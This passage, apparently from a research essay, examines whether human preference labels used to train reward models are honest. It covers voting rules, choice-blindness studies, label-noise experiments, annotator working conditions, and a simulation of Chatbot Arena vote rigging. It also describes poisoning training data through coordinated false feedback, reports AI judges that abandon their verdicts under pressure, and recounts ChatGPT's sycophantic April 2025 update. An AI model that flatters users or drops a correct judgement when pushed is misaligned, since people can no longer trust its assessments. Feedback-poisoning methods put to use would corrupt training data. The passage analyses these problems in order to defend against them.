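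People do respond to a mechanism's incentives when the incentives are easy to see. Freer and colleagues note that experiments consistently find much more misreporting under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. The Boston mechanism fills places from first choices before it considers second choices, so a family can easily see that if it fails to get a popular first choice, its second choice may already be full. The difference between a strategy-proof mechanism and a merely regret-free one is much subtler, and there is no good evidence here that participants noticed it.

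This is mildly encouraging for developers considering regret-free rules, since giving up strategy-proofness might reduce honesty only slightly. But it also means that either kind of rule might do little to make labels more honest. Failed lies also matter differently for reward models than for school placements. Most of the parents' false rankings left their own placements unchanged under deferred acceptance, but a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons uses every label, including those from annotators who gain nothing by lying.

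### Whether people act to avoid regret

A regret-free rule might also keep people honest if they expect to regret a bad choice and try to avoid it. Economists have tested this idea in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Suppose Omar would pay up to £10 for a lamp. He bids £6 and loses to a bid of £7. If the auctioneer reveals the winning bid, he will know that he missed a bargain, and if he expects to feel bad about this, he may bid more. If he had won and learned that the next bid was only £4, he might have regretted paying so much. *Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* predicts that people will bid more if they expect to regret missing a bargain and less if they expect to regret overpaying.

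In *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, Filiz and Ozbay (2006) told bidders in advance what they would learn about the other bids. Some would see the winning bid if they lost, some would see the second-highest bid if they won, and the rest would learn nothing. Each auction took place only once, so earlier disappointments could not affect the bids. The first group bid higher than the other two. Under standard auction theory, knowing the feedback rule in advance should make no difference, so the researchers attributed the higher bids to anticipated regret.

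*Does anticipated regret really matter?* (Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček, 2013) repeated the comparison with a large sample and four auction procedures, and found no systematic effect of feedback on bids. This is stronger evidence than the original result because it doesn't depend on one way of running the auction. Anticipated regret may still influence other decisions, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it to keep annotators honest.

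Even a reliable effect in auctions would not have confirmed the voting theory, because the auction experiments tested the feeling of regret, and the theory's formal definition leads to a different prediction. When Omar loses with his £6 bid, he knows without any feedback that a bid of £9 would either have lost too or have won him the lamp for £1 less than its value to him. The higher bid could have helped and could not have hurt, so by the definition for voters he regrets his bid whether or not he sees the winning one.

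Kube and Puppe's experiment gives a better reason to think that a regret-free rule could work, because its voters mostly avoided the lie that might have backfired. Ordinary caution is enough to explain their behaviour, so regret need not be involved. But caution, unlike the formal definition of a regret-free rule, depends on how likely people think a bad result is.

### When people know that their answers train a machine

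Unlike the voters and bidders in these experiments, who influenced a single result, annotators influence a model that will answer other people, and there is evidence that this changes how people respond. In 2024, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool reported experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People who knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers, although each rejection cost them money. They did so even when they would never face that AI themselves, and they continued after the training had ended.

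Sarah Cen and co-authors found similar behaviour in the same year with a music player they had built. Listeners who believed that the recommendation algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons more than listeners who believed it mainly used listening time. In a survey, some participants also said they ignore things they enjoy online to avoid getting too much of the same.

People who change their answers because they are training an AI are not necessarily answering falsely. A responder who rejects a low offer really does lose the money, and the rejection misleads only a developer who treats it as evidence of how people behave when no AI is learning from them. A listener who presses "like" more often may be reporting tastes they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Someone who enjoys a song but withholds the "like" is closer to Ruth, because the signal differs from their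 opinion of the song.

Whether a preference label is honest depends on the question that developers ask. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator might think the cliff road is better for a perfect driver but choose the inland road because the trained car might not be one. That label is false if the question is "Which drive was better?" but honest if it is "Which drive should the car learn from?", because the annotator's knowledge of the car's limits is relevant to the second question.

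To test whether people reason this way, the researchers showed participants pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Participants knew that their choices were meant to improve a self-driving car. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

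People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving did. The effect was small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.015). The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear whether the crashes made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both. The analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. This removed careless answers but also close calls, where beliefs might have mattered most.

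The study shows that beliefs about a model's abilities can affect labels. It can't show how awareness of training affects them, because it had no group without that awareness. It also didn't look for people who wanted to steer the car away from what other annotators preferred.

Labels that take the consequences into account may even improve the result. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent learned from artificial labels to cross a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 on average with labels that allowed for the random moves and −8.45 with labels made for a perfect agent. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, it scored 1.47 with the first kind of label and 3.11 with the second. So an annotator who thinks about consequences does not always help the model, even with accurate beliefs and good intentions.

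The researchers recommend that developers keep showing annotators what the current model does, partly so that annotators can see how their preferences affect training. This advice conflicts with the secrecy a regret-free rule needs, because annotators who watch the model change after each round of labels may learn a lot about their colleagues' preferences. An annotator like Ruth could then use the information that helps well-meaning annotators give useful labels to find a safe lie.

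### A test for preference labels

None of these experiments changed the rule for combining preference labels and measured whether the labels became more honest. Granić (2016), in *The problem of the divided majority*, came close to that design, but studied ordinary elections. Participants voted by plurality, approval or the Borda count, and knew either how preferences were distributed in the group or nothing about the other voters. The purpose was to see which candidates won. Tyszler and Schram, in *Information and Strategic Voting*, also varied what voters knew about one another, but only under plurality.

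An experiment on labels could use panels of five annotators who each rank the same four responses. The researchers would pay each annotator according to which kind of response the finished model gives, so they would know everyone's true ranking. For half the panels, they would fit a reward model to the pooled comparisons and return the top-scoring response, which amounts to using the Borda count. For the other half, they would apply the maxmin rule, which is regret-free for a panel of this size. Maxmin suits the comparison better than the veto rule because annotators under a veto could reorder their top three responses without affecting the result, and the researchers would count harmless carelessness as dishonesty.

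The feedback would also have to vary, with some panels learning only the winner after each round and others seeing every ranking. If the regret-free property matters to people, maxmin should produce more honest rankings than pooled comparisons when annotators see only the winner, and much of that advantage should disappear when they see the rankings. If maxmin did equally well in both conditions, something else would explain its success, such as the difficulty of working out how to manipulate an unfamiliar rule.

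Such a study would need about 330 independent annotators for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in honesty from 65% to 75%. That is three times as many as Freer and colleagues had for each mechanism. It would need more if annotators on the same panel influenced one another over several rounds. Payments would also give annotators clearer and steadier preferences than they may have in real work, where some people fail to notice when a researcher swaps their answer for the opposite one.

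## What studies of real annotation and live feedback show

Theorems about voting rules assume that each voter has a settled ranking of the alternatives and cares which one wins. Many real annotators seem to violate one or both assumptions. They also give bad labels for non-strategic reasons, such as haste, low pay or a misread instruction, which no voting rule would remove.

### Whether a label records a preference

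Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, each chose the better of two AI responses 20 times. For ten of these choices, a new page then showed one response and asked why the participant had selected it. On four of the ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they first found it with photographs of faces.

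Participants had already clicked on the response they preferred, and an annotation platform would have recorded that click, so the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. About a third of the explanations fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, so these participants probably remembered their reasons and didn't read the new text closely. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped text. Wu also notes that annotators in ordinary projects don't usually have to justify their labels and can often see both responses throughout.

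A more direct test is to have someone judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt helpfully. The researchers compared each annotator's ratings of very similar items and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

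The second figure is hard to interpret, because in four of the seven pairs of prompts one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Where both prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated a request about overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and a rewording of it 0.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were identical each time. The researchers judged that in 25 of these the annotator had no real preference. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, like the person who gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These 44 cases can't show how many labels lack a real preference, because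 the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. A person's ratings can also change while their preference between two responses stays the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five to judge whether each of the 150 PluriHarms prompts was harmful. According to their appendix, the majority's verdict changed for 17 prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to be both counts added together.

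The researchers also tested consistency differently for this result. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings, instead of comparing ratings of similar items. By this measure, an annotator who rated everything on a theme near 100 would look more consistent than one who carefully separated mild prompts from severe ones. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so it is unclear which half a developer should trust. *PluriHarms* (2026) adds that its annotators were all based in the United States and judged English prompts, not AI responses.

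Unstable preferences are a different problem from dishonest labels. The definition of regret-free truth-telling compares a ballot with the voter's true ranking, but someone who rates the same greeting 10 one day and 100 the next has no true ranking to misreport and no reason to lie. Preferences that people form on the spot are more troublesome, because an honest annotator may give whichever answer the question's wording suggests, and a voting rule would count it as that person's real opinion.

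### How much damage bad labels do

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models, using 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Before training each model, Wu reversed a random share of the labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between the better and worse responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out labels fell much more slowly than its score gap.

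| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs that the model orders differently from one trained on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the damage. But a halved gap is less serious than the changes of order in the last column. Random reversals pull every label share towards one half, which shrinks the differences between scores but tends to preserve their order. Halving every score has the same effect on a fully trained policy as doubling the penalty strength, so developers could compensate by halving the penalty.

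Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs whose responses were closest in score, the smaller model reordered 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Honest annotators probably also make the most mistakes on these close pairs.

Strategic labels can do more harm than random errors because they all push in one direction. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer the letter to the caveats. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, the letter still gets about 53 votes. But if six of the 55 support the blunt answer and falsely label the caveats as better than the letter, the caveats lead by 51 to 49. Wu's thresholds are therefore little help in estimating how many people like Ruth a project could tolerate.

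Wu told fifteen language models acting as judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the others accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu pressed thirteen of the models to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed it 91% of the time. These models are now old, and developers rarely argue with a judge about its verdict, so the tests show a possible weakness in AI judges more than a common fault in training data.

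### What honesty means when annotators have instructions

Most paid annotators are hired to apply written instructions, not to report their own tastes. According to Lambert, people outside the company normally don't see these instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them.

More recent annotation guides have leaked. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique several possible responses. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

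Ruth likes blunt answers, but under this guide she should probably mark one down for lacking warmth. That label would misreport her own taste but still be honest in the sense that matters to her employer, because her job, in Coyne's terms, is to stand in for the developers' judgement. If she followed her taste instead, she would be sincere but not doing her job. A rule that encourages her to report her favourite honestly would therefore not help the developers much.

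*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of reward models, gave AI judges nearly the same guideline as its human annotators. It removed only the sentences about using language models and, for judges without internet access, those about web searches. This makes sense if the guideline is supposed to determine the label, whoever applies it.

Labels can also mislead developers who forget what the instructions asked for. In 2023, some contractors who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard worried that they couldn't check the facts. Google replied that some of them may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy (Fortune, 2023). Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that the guidelines sometimes told raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and that some raters had as little as three minutes. Anyone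 who later treated such ratings as evidence of truth would be mistaken, even if every rater had followed the instructions.

If all annotators apply the same standard, they disagree mostly because of mistakes and different readings of the guide. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise, so it fits this case better than one where tastes conflict. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Lambert says it is an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Outsiders can't answer it while companies keep both the instructions and the labels private.

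### Effort, pay and AI tools

Working conditions give annotators other reasons to label badly. The Nation (2025) reported that one of Google's contractors paid its general raters starting at $16 an hour. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical advertised rates for specialist work in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, covers time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics.

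Some online platforms pay workers by the task, and only if the client approves the work, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. These workers have good reason to give the label the client seems to expect. This is also strategic behaviour, but the workers' aim is to get paid, and they may not care what the finished model does.

Other annotators have an AI do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor on OpenAI projects calls this "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. Contractors who review others' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work.

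*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to write text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. The rate for preference labels could be quite different, because a label takes one click and leaves no prose for a reviewer to inspect.

An AI can influence labels even when people make the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggestions made annotators more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. Annotators who saw the same suggestion could therefore agree closely without giving independent opinions. One remedy for this passivity is paying annotators to catch planted errors.

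Some annotators care about the finished model, though seldom about its style. Of the workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These annotators have a strategic reason to lie only if they think their labels can affect the model, and they may not think so. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Google says that its raters' scores help measure its systems but do not directly affect its models.

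One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one, sometimes to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses. This is a single anonymous account, but it is a direct admission of false labelling by someone who had a preference about the outcome.

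A regret-free rule would not stop this contractor. It removes one reason for people to hide which response they want to win, but a saboteur wants the worst response to win. It could also make sabotage easier. Suppose four annotators rank the letter first, then the blunt answer, the caveats and the refusal, and a saboteur submits the reverse order. Under the Borda count the letter still wins, with 12 points against 9 for the blunt answer. Under maxmin it can't win, because it is last on one ballot while the blunt answer and the caveats are last on none. It can't win under the veto rule for the same reason, since each last place counts as a veto.

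### Leaderboards and thumbs-up clicks

Companies that build chatbots have a much larger stake in people's comparisons than most annotators do. The Arena website ranks models by its visitors' votes, and a high rank is good publicity. Arena has also become a business, with revenue running at about $100 million a year, according to Lambert.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to simulate manipulation of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. A few hundred extra votes, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to improve a model's rank. The researchers ran their tests offline to avoid contaminating the real votes, so they showed that the leaderboard was vulnerable but not that anyone had rigged it. They also tested several defences and concluded that the leaderboard needed stronger ones.

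Rigged votes on Arena could affect reward models as well as publicity, because NVIDIA has used some Arena votes to train one. A regret-free rule would be a poor defence because it depends on secret tallies, whereas leaderboards publish their scores.

Honest feedback can also cause trouble, as it did in the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the newly added signal from users' clicks sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in small tests liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. An earlier statement, which a user posted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

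This could have happened without anyone lying. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed it. That doesn't mean they want a chatbot that flatters everyone, or that they will still be glad of the flattery a month later. A strategy-proof way of combining the clicks would have accurately summarized what users enjoyed in the moment, rather than how they want a chatbot to behave in general or over time.

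Organised clicking on feedback buttons is harder to assess. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who want to make chatbots useless by corrupting the data they learn from. People with that aim could also misuse feedback buttons, particularly since OpenAI has said that the clicks help to teach its models. OpenAI did not discuss coordinated feedback in its account of the sycophantic update. A burst of identical clicks might attract attention, but a group would be hard to tell apart from dissatisfied customers if its members clicked at ordinary times on responses that other users also disliked.

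### Why a careful misreport is hard to see

Searching an existing dataset for annotators like Ruth would present the same difficulty. Her false ranking puts the ready-made letter last, below a refusal to help, but someone who sincerely distrusts legal templates might rank it last too. Suppose 2% of annotators rank the letter last for strategic reasons, and 10% of the others do so honestly. A developer who discarded every ranking with the letter last would then lose about five honest rankings for each false one.

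Checking for consistency would not catch Ruth. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, which at 5% would add about $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. This can identify people who answer at random, but Ruth would rank the letter last both times. They acknowledge that a consistent annotator may still be applying a standard of their own. An annotator who ranks strategically may even be more consistent than an honest one who finds the choice difficult.

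Written explanations are not much better at revealing dishonest labels. When Wu's participants failed to notice that their choice had been swapped, their explanations were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. If people can unwittingly justify a choice they never made, a deliberate liar should have little trouble justifying a false label. The scarcity of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that strategic labelling is rare.

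Laboratory researchers can use payments to give participants known preferences. Developers can't do this with real annotators, but they could vary what annotators expect to happen to their labels. They could randomly assign people to label either for the next model's training or for a study of an old model, and truthfully tell each group which it was. If the training group ranked the most popular style last more often, some of its members would probably be misreporting, although others might sincerely judge differently because the consequences were real. Even a clear difference would give developers only a rough idea of how many labels were false, and they still wouldn't know which ones.
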